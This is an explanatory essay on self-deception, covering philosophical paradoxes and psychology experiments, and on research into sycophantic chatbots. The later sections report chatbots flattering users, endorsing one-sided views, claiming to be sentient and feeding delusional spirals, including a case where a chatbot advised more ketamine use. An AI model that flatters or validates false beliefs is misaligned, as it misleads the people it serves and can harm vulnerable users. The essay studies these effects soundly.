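Suppose that 5 per cent of a chatbot's replies are misleading, and that a user judges 57 per cent of misleading replies and 57 per cent of honest ones correctly. Out of 1,000 replies, 50 are misleading and she flags about 28 of them. She also wrongly flags 43 per cent of the 950 honest replies, or about 408. The share of her alarms that are correct is

(0.05 × 0.57) / (0.05 × 0.57 + 0.95 × 0.43) = 0.065

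or about 6.5 per cent. Before her suspicion, the chance that a given reply was misleading was 5 per cent, so the alarm has told her very little.

The festival game did not measure these two rates, because its players always chose between one honest and one deceptive chatbot and never judged one on its own. A user who did equally well in the game might flag nearly every reply at home, or none. Bond and DePaulo's judges did assess statements as true or false, and if users flagged replies at the same rates, about 6 per cent of their alarms would be correct. Honest replies are so much more common that even a user who judged both kinds correctly 75.6 per cent of the time would be wrong in about six out of seven alarms.

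Whether such alarms are useful depends on what the user does next. If she rejects every reply she flags, she loses about 408 honest replies to avoid 28 misleading ones. If she checks the flagged replies against another source, she examines 44 per cent of all replies and can catch up to 57 per cent of the misleading ones. Checking the same number at random would catch up to 44 per cent, so most of the benefit comes from checking replies rather than from choosing which ones to check.

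## How do people deceive themselves?

People often deceive themselves by treating evidence unfairly when they want something to be true. They look harder for support than for problems, accept weaker proof, or stop looking once they like the answer. Experiments show that money and the chance to impress others can bias people's judgments about themselves. The evidence is much weaker for the idea that people can know the truth and hide it from themselves.

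In *Self-deception as self-signalling*, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) describe an incident that one of them witnessed over drinks. A doctoral student with nothing to show for about six years' work announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. A friend smiled and told her she would never finish it, and she threw a glass of sherry in his face. She may have believed what she said, but her anger is odd if she was sure of it.

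### Two paradoxes

When one person deceives another, the deceiver usually knows the truth and the victim believes something false. If the student deceived herself in the same way, then as the deceiver she believed that she would not finish, and as the victim she believed that she would. It is hard to see how anyone could consciously hold both beliefs at once. Philosophers call this the static paradox, because it concerns her state of mind at a single moment.

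The dynamic paradox concerns how she got into that state. A trick works only on someone who does not see through it, and she would know about any trick she was playing on herself. If she decided to ignore her missing chapters to feel confident, she would know why she felt confident.

A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most think people plainly do something like it, and they try to explain either how one mind can keep the roles of deceiver and deceived apart or why it does not need to.

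### Keeping the deceiver apart from the deceived

Intentionalists, who hold that people deceive themselves on purpose, have to explain why people don't see through their own plans. One answer is that they forget them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an official who breaks the law and destroys the records. She also forges diary entries and emails that make her look innocent, knowing that she will probably forget doing so. When investigators arrive a year later, she reads the forged diary and sincerely believes that she was not involved. She meant to deceive herself and succeeded, without ever believing at the same time that she was involved and that she was not.

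This avoids both paradoxes, but few real cases look like it. Self-deception often seems to happen immediately, as when a philosopher reads accurate criticisms in a rejection letter and stays convinced that the article is excellent. And because the official has forgotten the truth, she has no reason to feel the unease that made the student throw her drink.

Other intentionalists divide the mind instead. In the strongest versions, one part of the mind has its own beliefs, desires and intentions and deceives the rest. Donald Davidson thought a boundary between the conflicting attitudes was enough. The student's belief that she would fail could then lead her to believe she would pass, without her considering the two beliefs together.

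These theories explain one puzzling thing by assuming another. Even intentionalists generally agree that a good theory should divide the mind only in ways that psychologists already need to explain ordinary behaviour. Some research suggests that people can flexibly pursue goals they are unaware of. This would help the intentionalists, but philosophers dispute whether the research applies to self-deception.

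### Biased reasoning without a plan

Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that both paradoxes come from comparing self-deception with lying to someone else. He is among the philosophers who accept that one person can deceive another by accident, as Steffi may have done when she mentioned the talk on Lewis. Self-deception is not an innocent mistake like hers, because a wish lies behind it, but it need not involve a plan either. Mele gives four conditions that are together enough for someone to deceive herself into a belief:

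- The belief is false.
- Her wishes bias the way she treats the evidence about it.
- This biased treatment causes her to acquire the belief.
- The evidence she has at the time gives better support to the opposite belief.

None of these conditions requires the student to know the truth or intend to hide it. She could want to finish, dwell on her one good draft and never conclude that she was going to fail. This avoids the static paradox, because she holds only one of the two beliefs, and the dynamic paradox, because there is no plan for her to detect.

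The main objection is that this account doesn't explain the sherry. If the student were merely biased, she should have been comfortable in her false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which Ellen says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results. When her teacher emails her about her performance, she feels a flash of dread and leaves the message unread. Critics say some part of Ellen must know she is failing, or she would have nothing to avoid.

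Mele replies that a suspicion is enough. He treats any confidence above 50 per cent as belief, so Ellen could believe with 70 per cent confidence that she is passing and still see a 30 per cent chance that the email contains bad news. This seems right for Ellen and probably for the student. It seems less plausible for a cancer specialist described by the philosopher Amélie Rorty. The specialist denies that she has cancer, but she draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters that hint at her departure. But if she knows that she is dying and only says otherwise, it is not clear that she has deceived herself.

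Mele later added two conditions. The person consciously thinks there is a significant chance she is wrong, and she mistakes her biased reasoning for a proper critical inquiry. The second condition responds to the philosopher Richard Holton's objection that someone who readily admits to ignoring evidence against a cherished belief is wilfully ignorant but not mistaken about herself.

### How a wish changes a belief

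Psychologists call the process motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. The bias can begin with the search for evidence. Even people with no stake in an idea tend to look for cases that fit it, and what people want to be true can influence which idea they test. In one of Mele's examples, a historian hopes that Plato shared her own philosophical position. She combs the texts for support and consults commentaries that are likely to agree with her. She finds obscure passages that support her reading but misses obvious ones that contradict it.

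People can also demand less proof of a welcome claim because wrongly rejecting it would hurt more than wrongly accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, who loves a particular chocolate and hopes that its maker does not exploit farmers. Suppose that giving up the chocolate for no reason would feel four times as bad to him as eating it in ignorance. To minimise the expected harm from a mistake, he should go on believing that the maker does not exploit farmers until he is more than 80 per cent sure that it does. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation and stood to lose his credibility, eating the chocolate in ignorance might instead be four times as bad as giving it up for no reason, and a 20 per cent chance of exploitation would be enough to change his mind.

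This helps with another objection to Mele, that people want many things to be true without coming to believe them. Josh wants the same thing in both cases, but he deceives himself only when a comforting mistake would have minor consequences. The answer is incomplete, because two people with the same wish, facing the same consequences if they are wrong, might still reach different conclusions.

In an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, which Mele describes, people resisted an unwelcome claim. Seventy-five women and 86 men read an article alleging that caffeine could give women a disease associated with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, who were not at risk according to the article, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones, so familiarity with coffee does not explain the women's doubts.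 When the article described a milder danger, the difference among the women disappeared. The women who consumed a lot of caffeine may have searched the article for flaws or read it less carefully, and they could have done either without intending to deceive themselves.

Stopping early is harder to notice, because the person may give every piece of evidence its proper weight. Suppose a good chapter pleases two readers in three and a bad one pleases one in three. Praise then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the chapter being good, and criticism has a ratio of 1/2. If the student's chapter is bad and she asks three readers, there is a 26 per cent chance that most will like it. If she asks up to three readers about the same chapter but stops as soon as favourable opinions outnumber unfavourable ones, her chance of ending with a favourable majority rises to 41 per cent.

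Her arithmetic can be correct. If she started from even odds and the first reader praised the chapter, she is entitled to be 67 per cent confident in it. Her wish affected only when she stopped asking, and so which of her mistakes she had a chance to correct. Mele does not think the fourth condition is always necessary because, in cases like this, the evidence a person has after a slanted search may favour the false belief.

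Reinterpretation changes what the evidence seems to mean. Another of Mele's characters, Sid, wants his classmate Roz to love him. When she refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he decides she is playing hard to get. A refusal is more likely if she doesn't love him than if she does, so its likelihood ratio for the claim that she loves him is below 1. Sid treats the ratio as above 1, so each refusal makes him surer that she loves him.

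### When good news counts for more

A much milder distortion can also lead a long way from the truth. Suppose the student starts out 50 per cent confident that she will finish on time, and then receives four welcome signals with a likelihood ratio of 2 and four unwelcome ones with a ratio of 1/2. A fair reasoner multiplies her starting odds of 1 by all eight ratios:

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1

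She is back at 50 per cent. The calculation is easier in log-odds, a scale on which pieces of evidence add up instead of multiplying. If each doubling of the odds counts as +1 and each halving as −1, the eight signals sum to zero. Now suppose that the student gives each unwelcome signal only half its weight:

(4 × 1) − (4 × ½) = 2

Doubling even odds twice gives odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. She has not ignored any of the bad news, and she could truthfully say that it lowered her confidence.

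More evidence does not correct the bias. Twenty signals of each kind would leave her odds at about 1,000 to 1. If she were really going to miss the deadline, unwelcome signals of this strength would arrive about twice as often as welcome ones. Because she gives unwelcome signals half weight, two of them would only cancel one welcome signal, so on average she would learn nothing from evidence that should convince her she was wrong.

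Whether people weigh evidence this way is less certain. In the experiment in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, people took an IQ test and then got noisy feedback about how they compared with others. Some had first read that IQ tests predict intelligence and future productivity, and others that the tests are not a valid measure of intelligence. By varying how much the result mattered to people's self-image, the researchers showed that people gave substantially more weight to good news than to bad because they enjoyed thinking well of themselves. People who received more bad news also softened it by playing down the importance of the test.

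However, *The ego is no fool* (Burro and Castagnetti, 2024) describes the wider evidence as inconclusive, listing two papers that found this kind of bias and four that looked for it but did not find it. Later work has tried to identify when the bias appears. The student's half weight is therefore an illustration, not a measured average.

A famous survey found that 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, but this is also weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec point out that people may give extra weight to the criteria that favour them. If one professor cares most about teaching and another about publications, each could assess the evidence fairly and still rate themselves above average.

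### Can someone know the truth and not know it?

Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, proposed that self-deception requires a person to hold two contradictory beliefs at once, to be unaware of one of them, and to have a motive for being unaware of it. To show that people can hold such beliefs, they had 60 undergraduates identify recorded voices, including their own, which people often dislike hearing. They also measured the skin's electrical response, which changes with arousal. Some students said their own voice belonged to someone else while their skin reacted as it usually does when people recognise themselves.

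In a second experiment, also with 60 undergraduates, Gur and Sackeim first gave some students an experience of failure and others an experience of success. The failure group more often failed to recognise their own voices, and the success group made more mistakes about other people's voices. This fits the idea that people avoid themselves when they feel bad about themselves.

Later findings undermine this interpretation. *Voice recognition and self-deception* (Gibbins and Douglas, 1985) reports almost exactly the same results when the voice was not the participant's own. If the skin also reacts to other voices that people misidentify, the mismatch can be explained without a wish to hide from oneself. Gibbins and Douglas also offer other explanations for the effects of success and failure. Mele adds that a skin response is not a belief, since the body may react to a familiar sound before the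 person has recognised it at any level.

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) gave 38 undergraduates a reason to cheat on a medical test. The students held a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. They were then told that people have one of two types of heart, and that the type affects both life expectancy and tolerance of cold after exercise. Some heard that the healthier type increased this tolerance, and others heard that it reduced their tolerance. After a minute on an exercise bike, the students put their arms back in the water.

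Nothing the students did with their arms could change which type of heart they had. Yet most students' tolerance shifted in the direction they thought was healthier, and most denied consciously trying to change it, according to the Stanford University News Service. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec note that the minority who admitted trying were pessimistic about their hearts. These students had tried to deceive themselves and recognized that they were doing so, as the dynamic paradox would predict.

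Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the deniers also knew, without being aware of it, that they had tried to shift their tolerance. Mele thinks this hidden knowledge is unnecessary to explain the result, since the wish for a healthy heart could have led the students both to shift their tolerance and to believe that they were not doing so. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that the students manufactured evidence rather than just misreading it, and that something in them must have registered how long they would naturally have lasted in order to overshoot or undershoot it. The experiment cannot settle whether to call that a belief, but it gives good reason to think that people can act on a wish and sincerely deny doing so.

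Thirty-eight students is a small group, but a different task provides some support. In Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), *Self-deception requires vagueness*, people tracked dots on a screen as fast as they could, after learning that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. Across four experiments, they deceived themselves when the feedback on their speed used vague terms, but not when it gave precise values. Exact figures presumably left them less room to misread what they were doing.

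### Paying for a flattering answer

In both experiments from before 1985, people lost nothing by deceiving themselves. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec wanted to see whether people would still do it if it lost them money. They showed 100 Korean characters to 85 Princeton students who were unfamiliar with the script, and asked whether each character looked more male or more female. Students earned 2 cents each time they agreed with the majority of an earlier group. They then saw the same characters in a new order. This time they also guessed, before each character appeared, whether it would be male or female, and earned another 2 cents for each correct guess.

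The guesses were pure luck. A student who had guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character could admit the miss or decide that the character looked rather male after all. The earlier group had already fixed the answers, so changing her judgment could not make the guess correct. It also put 2 cents at risk, but it let her feel that her guesses were going well.

One group of students competed for $40 bonuses that went to the three best guessers. They changed their original judgment to match their guess on 23.4 per cent of trials, and changed it away from their guess on 8.6 per cent. If they had only been inconsistent, the two figures would have been about equal. In the other group, where bonuses went to the three students who classified the characters most accurately, the figures were 18.3 and 11.7 per cent. The bias towards the guess was therefore more than twice as large when a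 bonus depended on guessing well (14.8 percentage points against 6.6). Among the students with the strongest bias, accuracy in classifying the characters fell from 66.2 to 62.8 per cent.

Students with a moderate bias became more confident after an answer that confirmed their guess, but those with the strongest bias did not. The most biased students had confirmed 76 per cent of their guesses. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, who did not measure awareness directly, suspect that these students found their record too good to believe.

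They explain this with a theory called self-signalling, in which people learn about themselves from what they say and do, and choose some of their words and actions because these seem to bring good news about themselves. People can keep doing this after they stop believing the good news. The doctoral student may get little reassurance from saying that she will finish on time, but saying that she won't would be a damning admission. She keeps saying that she will in order to avoid that admission, which would explain why she was so touchy about the subject.

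The experiment is good evidence that hope can influence people's judgment even when it costs them money. The size of the effect is less clear, because a bonus for accurate classification also gives people a reason to look more carefully, which may explain part of the difference between the groups.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception survived evolution, even though being wrong seems like a disadvantage, because it helps people deceive each other. People who believe their own exaggerations don't have to keep two versions of events in mind, as liars do, and don't risk giving themselves away through nerves.

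Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether people grow more confident in their own ability when they expect to persuade others of it. In Munich, 288 people took an intelligence test, and half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Everyone privately estimated their chance of having scored in the top two of their group of four, and was paid in a way that rewarded honest estimates. Since half of each group is in the top two, the average estimate should have been 50 per cent. It was 57.8 per cent among those who knew nothing about the later meetings and 62.0 per cent among those who expected to persuade someone.

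That difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without one unusually pessimistic person in the comparison group. But the team repeated this part of the experiment with 400 people and found a larger difference, 60.8 per cent against 54.4.

They also tested whether confidence persuades. Before the meetings, each contestant privately saw a ball whose colour correctly showed, three times out of four, whether they were in the top two. People who had done equally well could therefore become more or less confident by luck. Each contestant then told an "employer", in a single sentence, the probability that they were in the top two. Every extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by 0.32 points. About half of this effect seemed to come from the number the contestant stated and half from how they came across.

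Expecting to persuade someone raised confidence by about 4 to 6 points, an increase that at this rate would raise an employer's estimate by only 1 to 2 points. Real interviews last longer than one sentence, which could make the benefit larger or give the employer more chances to notice that the confidence is inflated. The researchers taught some employers to spot lies, but a fault in the randomisation made those results hard to interpret.

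A separate team, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), reached similar conclusions in *Strategically delusional*. People were more likely to overestimate their test performance when they expected to persuade others of it. When participants could gather information about how they had done, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news, and the resulting confidence made them more persuasive. Their selective search thus served the purpose that Trivers proposed. William von Hippel, a member of the team, had developed the theory with Trivers.

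Some research on convenient beliefs has not held up as well. A well-known 2015 experiment reported that people distort their beliefs about others when this gives them an excuse to be less generous. Verrina (2025) ran a similar experiment with a larger sample and did not find the effect, and if anything, beliefs leaned in the opposite direction.

Even if self-deception helps people persuade each other, it may not have evolved for that purpose. People might do it just because it feels good. In their follow-up, Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for other motives, including the pleasure of expecting a good result and a wish to feel less guilty about lying. They found no evidence for these and some tentative evidence for the persuasion motive, but we can learn little from one laboratory task about how the habit began.

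Harnad (2010), in *Deceiving Ourselves About Self-Deception*, asks why people would need to evolve self-deception in order to deceive others. If people were merely machines for surviving and reproducing, they could misinform others without misinforming themselves. Natural selection might instead have removed the nervous signs that give liars away. Trivers's supporters need to explain why that was harder than distorting what people believe.

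McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, object that the theory overlooks the moral discomfort of lying and assumes that self-deceivers believe what they say. They suggest that people may deceive themselves mainly to keep seeing themselves as decent, with fooling others without guilt as a side benefit. The Princeton students with the strongest bias kept giving the flattering answer without becoming more confident in it. Someone in that position still has something to hide, so she lacks the advantage that supposedly makes self-deception worthwhile.

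The theory also has trouble with false beliefs that nobody would want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a jealous husband who decides on scant, ambiguous evidence that his wife is having an affair. Believing this does not make him more impressive to anyone. The consequences of error explain his belief better. He dreads being made a fool of more than suspecting her unfairly, so he needs very little proof.

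## Does self-deception make people easier for a machine to mislead?

Self-deception probably makes people easier to mislead when they want a particular answer and ask a chatbot that tends to give it, but the evidence is indirect. Flattering chatbots have made people more certain that they were in the right, and people trusted them more than chatbots that gave disapproving answers. But chatbots also mislead people who don't want a particular answer, and they often talk people out of their beliefs.

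The suspected link between self-deception and being misled by a machine depends on three claims: people demand less proof of what they want to hear, a flattering chatbot will provide that proof when asked, and people who think they are immune to flattery don't check what it tells them.

### What praise is worth

Suppose the doctoral student who threw the sherry asks a chatbot whether her plan for finishing her dissertation is a good one. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is. The chatbot praises 95 per cent of good plans and 90 per cent of bad ones. If it praises hers, the probability that the plan is good becomes

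(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.51

So the praise should raise her confidence in the plan from 50 per cent to about 51. If she wrongly assumes that the chatbot praises only 30 per cent of bad plans, rather than 90 per cent, she will arrive at 76 per cent even though her arithmetic is correct.

She would learn more from this chatbot's criticism than from its praise. It criticises 10 per cent of bad plans and 5 per cent of good ones, so criticism should lower her confidence to 33 per cent. Her mistaken assumption would make her overreact and lower it to 7 per cent, but the chatbot rarely criticises. If half of all plans are good, it praises 92.5 per cent of all plans, and someone who made her mistake about every plan would be, on average, 71 per cent confident that a plan was good.

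She might innocently assume 30 per cent because her human supervisors are that strict and nobody has told her that chatbots flatter. Or she might know that they flatter but ignore this because she likes the praise. Only the second is self-deception, but she ends up at 76 per cent either way. An experiment can therefore show that flattery works without showing that people deceived themselves.

### Do people ask less of a welcome answer?

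The best evidence that self-deception makes people easier for a machine to mislead comes from how people judge chatbots that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people hold short conversations about divisive subjects such as gun control and abortion. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy, and others talked to one that challenged their views. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased.

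Both kinds of chatbot were following instructions to take a side, so a fair judge should have noticed bias in both. But wanting to be right is only one possible explanation for failing to do so. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of her view can reasonably think that an adviser who shares it is more likely to be competent. She would trust the chatbot that agreed with her more, even if she would be delighted to learn that she was wrong.

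In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found the same preference when people asked about personal conflicts. Participants rated flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than disapproving ones. In the two experiments for which the paper gives a percentage, they were also 13 per cent more willing to return to the flattering chatbot. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that people who talked to the disapproving chatbot described it this way about as often. So people did not seem to notice that the flattering chatbot was taking their side.

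### Do chatbots supply it?

Chatbots agree too readily. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done, and the models endorsed the person's actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

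The habit extends to practical decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on choices such as how to invest or how much money to give away, then let most of them discuss the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that their chatbot was about as sycophantic as average. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

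User ratings can encourage flattery, as they did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Similarly, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) report in *Who's in Charge?* that conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than usual. But people seem to want only so much flattery. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic than normal, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again.

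### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, people imagined they had written a Reddit post that the forum had condemned, and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

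| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how human the reply sounded | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, varying who people thought had replied | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The figures are differences between people who received flattering replies and people who received disapproving ones. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had been flattered. There was no neutral group, so disapproval may have caused part of the difference by making people humbler, rather than flattery making them more stubborn. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies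 as implicit approval.

The effect was smallest where people had really quarrelled with someone, though one might expect it to be largest there if a wish to be in the right were driving these results. This counts against the self-deception account but doesn't refute it, because people have had time to form a firm view of their own quarrels, whereas someone reading about an imaginary one has little to go on except the reply.

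*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues that used a conversation about owning cats and dogs as a neutral comparison. Sycophantic chatbots made people's political views more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. In the third experiment, some chatbots validated people without offering any facts, to separate the effects of validation and information. One-sided facts made views more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This suggests that people's beliefs changed more because they heard one-sided evidence than because they felt flattered.

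One-sided evidence can mislead people even when they don't care what the answer is. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "each number is two more than the last". After each guess, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave another example. An example such as 8, 10, 12 would make the narrow guess look right, while 2, 8, 14 would show it was wrong.

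When the examples were random even numbers, 29.5 per cent of people found the rule. When the chatbot behaved normally, only 5.9 per cent did, and people still became more confident in their answers. A chatbot instructed to make people feel intelligent did no worse (11.8 per cent). Few people can have strongly wanted one rule over another. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person who takes the examples for a fair sample will grow more certain without getting closer to the truth.

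### Evidence on the other side

Conlon and Schwardmann pose the most serious challenge to fears about flattery, because they compared people who used a chatbot with people who made the same decisions alone. With the chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. They should have ended up further apart if flattery pushes people further the way they already lean. The gap narrowed at least marginally in 10 of the 30 kinds of decision and widened in only one. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82 per cent expected the gap to widen.

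Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect, but people still ended up no further apart than those who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. The student would be doing this if she knew that the chatbot praised 90 per cent of bad plans and she therefore moved only to 51 per cent. She would go wrong only if the chatbot flattered her more than she was used to. People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users, which fits this explanation.

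This is good evidence that ordinary chatbot advice does not usually make people more extreme. It is weaker evidence about self-deception, because few people's self-respect depends on a stock-market forecast. Someone who wants to hear that she was right to stop speaking to her sister has more reason not to discount a chatbot's flattery. Cheng and colleagues studied cases like hers, but did not compare people who had used a chatbot with people who had not.

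Some results from political conversations also don't fit the idea that people eagerly accept support for their own side. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which GPT-4 was instructed to strengthen some people's views and weaken others'. It reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could increase their confidence. A conference abstract, apparently about the same experiment, gives the reduction as about 4 percentage points (Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*). Rathje and colleagues did find that agreement made people more certain, but they used newer models and different instructions, either of which could explain the conflict.

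Yeo and colleagues' deceptive arguments also changed people's views more often when they opposed what people already thought. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations in which an AI simply supplied relevant facts and counterarguments reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories they already held by about 11.6 points. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect.

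Part of the explanation is again that people who already hold a view have less room to move towards it than away from it. Prior belief is also a poor measure of what people want. A patient may believe she is seriously ill and badly want to be wrong, so she would welcome an argument against her belief.

A better test would compare people who are equally unsure about something and differ only in what they hope is true. Kunda's caffeine experiment came close, since everyone read the same article but only some had reason to dread its conclusion. Researchers could adapt it by having a chatbot give everyone the same weak reassurance. If heavy coffee drinkers with reason to worry believed the reassurance more than those without, that would be direct evidence that wishes make people easier for a machine to mislead.

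### Finding an accomplice

Self-deception often involves other people. In *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, Wehofsits (2023) points out that people need others to confirm beliefs that matter to them, especially when they have doubts. One of her examples is a despotic boss who lets his staff know that he wants to hear how brilliant he is. They depend on his goodwill, so they feign approval. As long as he doesn't realise they are pretending, he takes their praise as evidence, and their deception sustains his self-deception.

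People can arrange this kind of support by choosing company that agrees with them, or by controlling what others know. Wehofsits takes this distinction from the philosopher Roy Dings, whose character Eleanor drops the names of famous authors so that people will treat her as an intellectual. Chatbots make both easier, because a user can switch to a more agreeable chatbot, and a chatbot usually knows only what she tells it about a quarrel.

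But this raises a puzzle much like the paradoxes of self-deception. If Eleanor knows that she has fooled her friends, their admiration is no evidence that she is an intellectual. If she sincerely believes that she is one, she is passing on her own mistake rather than deceiving them. Wehofsits concludes that a person cannot fully deceive herself and others about the same thing at the same time.

Her solution is to spread the process out over time. Eleanor first believes that she is highly intellectual, then has to admit that she isn't. She still deceives her friends into thinking she is. Later she forgets that she deceived them, and their admiration helps restore her original belief.

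Much the same could happen with a chatbot. Suppose a man describes an argument with his brother but leaves out the insult that started it, and the chatbot replies that his anger is understandable. That evening the reply gives him little comfort, because he knows the omission made it so favourable. A month later he remembers the reply but has forgotten the omission. Unlike Eleanor's friends, though, the chatbot may have kept a transcript, and he can find out what he left out if he is willing to reread it.

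Wehofsits was writing about people, and nobody has shown that chatbot users commonly do this. But her account highlights that users write part of the evidence on which the chatbot bases its verdict, and an experiment with a fixed set of facts would miss this.

### Delusional spirals

In the worst cases, people have come to believe extraordinary things over weeks of conversation with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another user, Allan Brooks, came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

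When Chandra and colleagues wrote, the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 such cases, and reports had linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths. These links do not prove that a chatbot was the cause. Some people develop delusions without using a chatbot, and becoming ill may lead someone to talk to one for longer.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 15.5 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages.

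Those figures don't show what caused the spirals, because the researchers kept only logs that contained delusional thinking and had no comparison group of ordinary users. Since chatbots flatter nearly everyone, 80 per cent might not be unusual. Chatbots' claims to be sentient were more common in long conversations, but Moore and colleagues say these could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

Spirals also seem to be rare. In 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so that could still be a large number of conversations. In some of those studied, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or a user's grand spiritual identity, with words such as "CONFIRMED". Some users acted on conspiracy theories it had validated.

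Wishful thinking fits Brooks's case better than Torres's. Many people would like to have made a great discovery, but it is hard to see why anyone would want to be trapped in a false universe. Fear can also bias how people treat evidence, as it did for the jealous husband. But Chandra and colleagues show that a spiral can happen without wishful thinking or fear.

Researchers simulated conversations between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user who starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, choosing the false claim with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot then reports one of two facts, each of which has a 60 per cent chance of supporting the truth. Sometimes it picks a fact at random, and sometimes it picks whichever better supports the opinion she just stated.

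Consider a chatbot that always flatters but never lies. If the user states the false claim, it can find a fact to support her unless both facts point to the truth, which happens 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). She therefore gets a misleading fact 64 per cent of the time. If she states the true claim, she gets one only 16 per cent of the time. When her confidence in the false claim is q, the chance that the next fact will mislead her is

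0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

This exceeds one half once q is above 71 per cent. From then on, if she believes the chatbot is impartial, true facts will tend to move her further from the truth. A few unlucky facts early on might have been enough to bring her to 71 per cent.

Chandra and colleagues counted a spiral as catastrophic if the simulated user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false claim. When the chatbot was free to lie and always flattered, half of the unsuspecting users had catastrophic spirals. Limiting the chatbot to true facts made these spirals less common but did not eliminate them. The simulation shows that a person can fall into a spiral without lying to herself, but it can't show how often this happens to real people or how much worse a wish to believe the claim would make it.

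### Does thinking oneself immune make it worse?

None of these experiments tested the third claim by measuring how immune to flattery people felt and then recording whether they checked flattering answers. The claim sounds plausible, because people who think flattery doesn't work on them have no reason to check. The experiments can, however, show whether being on one's guard helps.

Chandra and colleagues simulated users who fully understood how a flattering chatbot works but had to infer how often theirs was flattering them. These users spiralled much less often than users without that knowledge, but they remained at risk when the chatbot flattered them in about half of its replies or fewer. When it flattered them more often, they noticed and stopped relying on it. A chatbot limited to true facts was more likely to mislead these wary users than one that could make things up, probably because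 selective truths are harder to detect.

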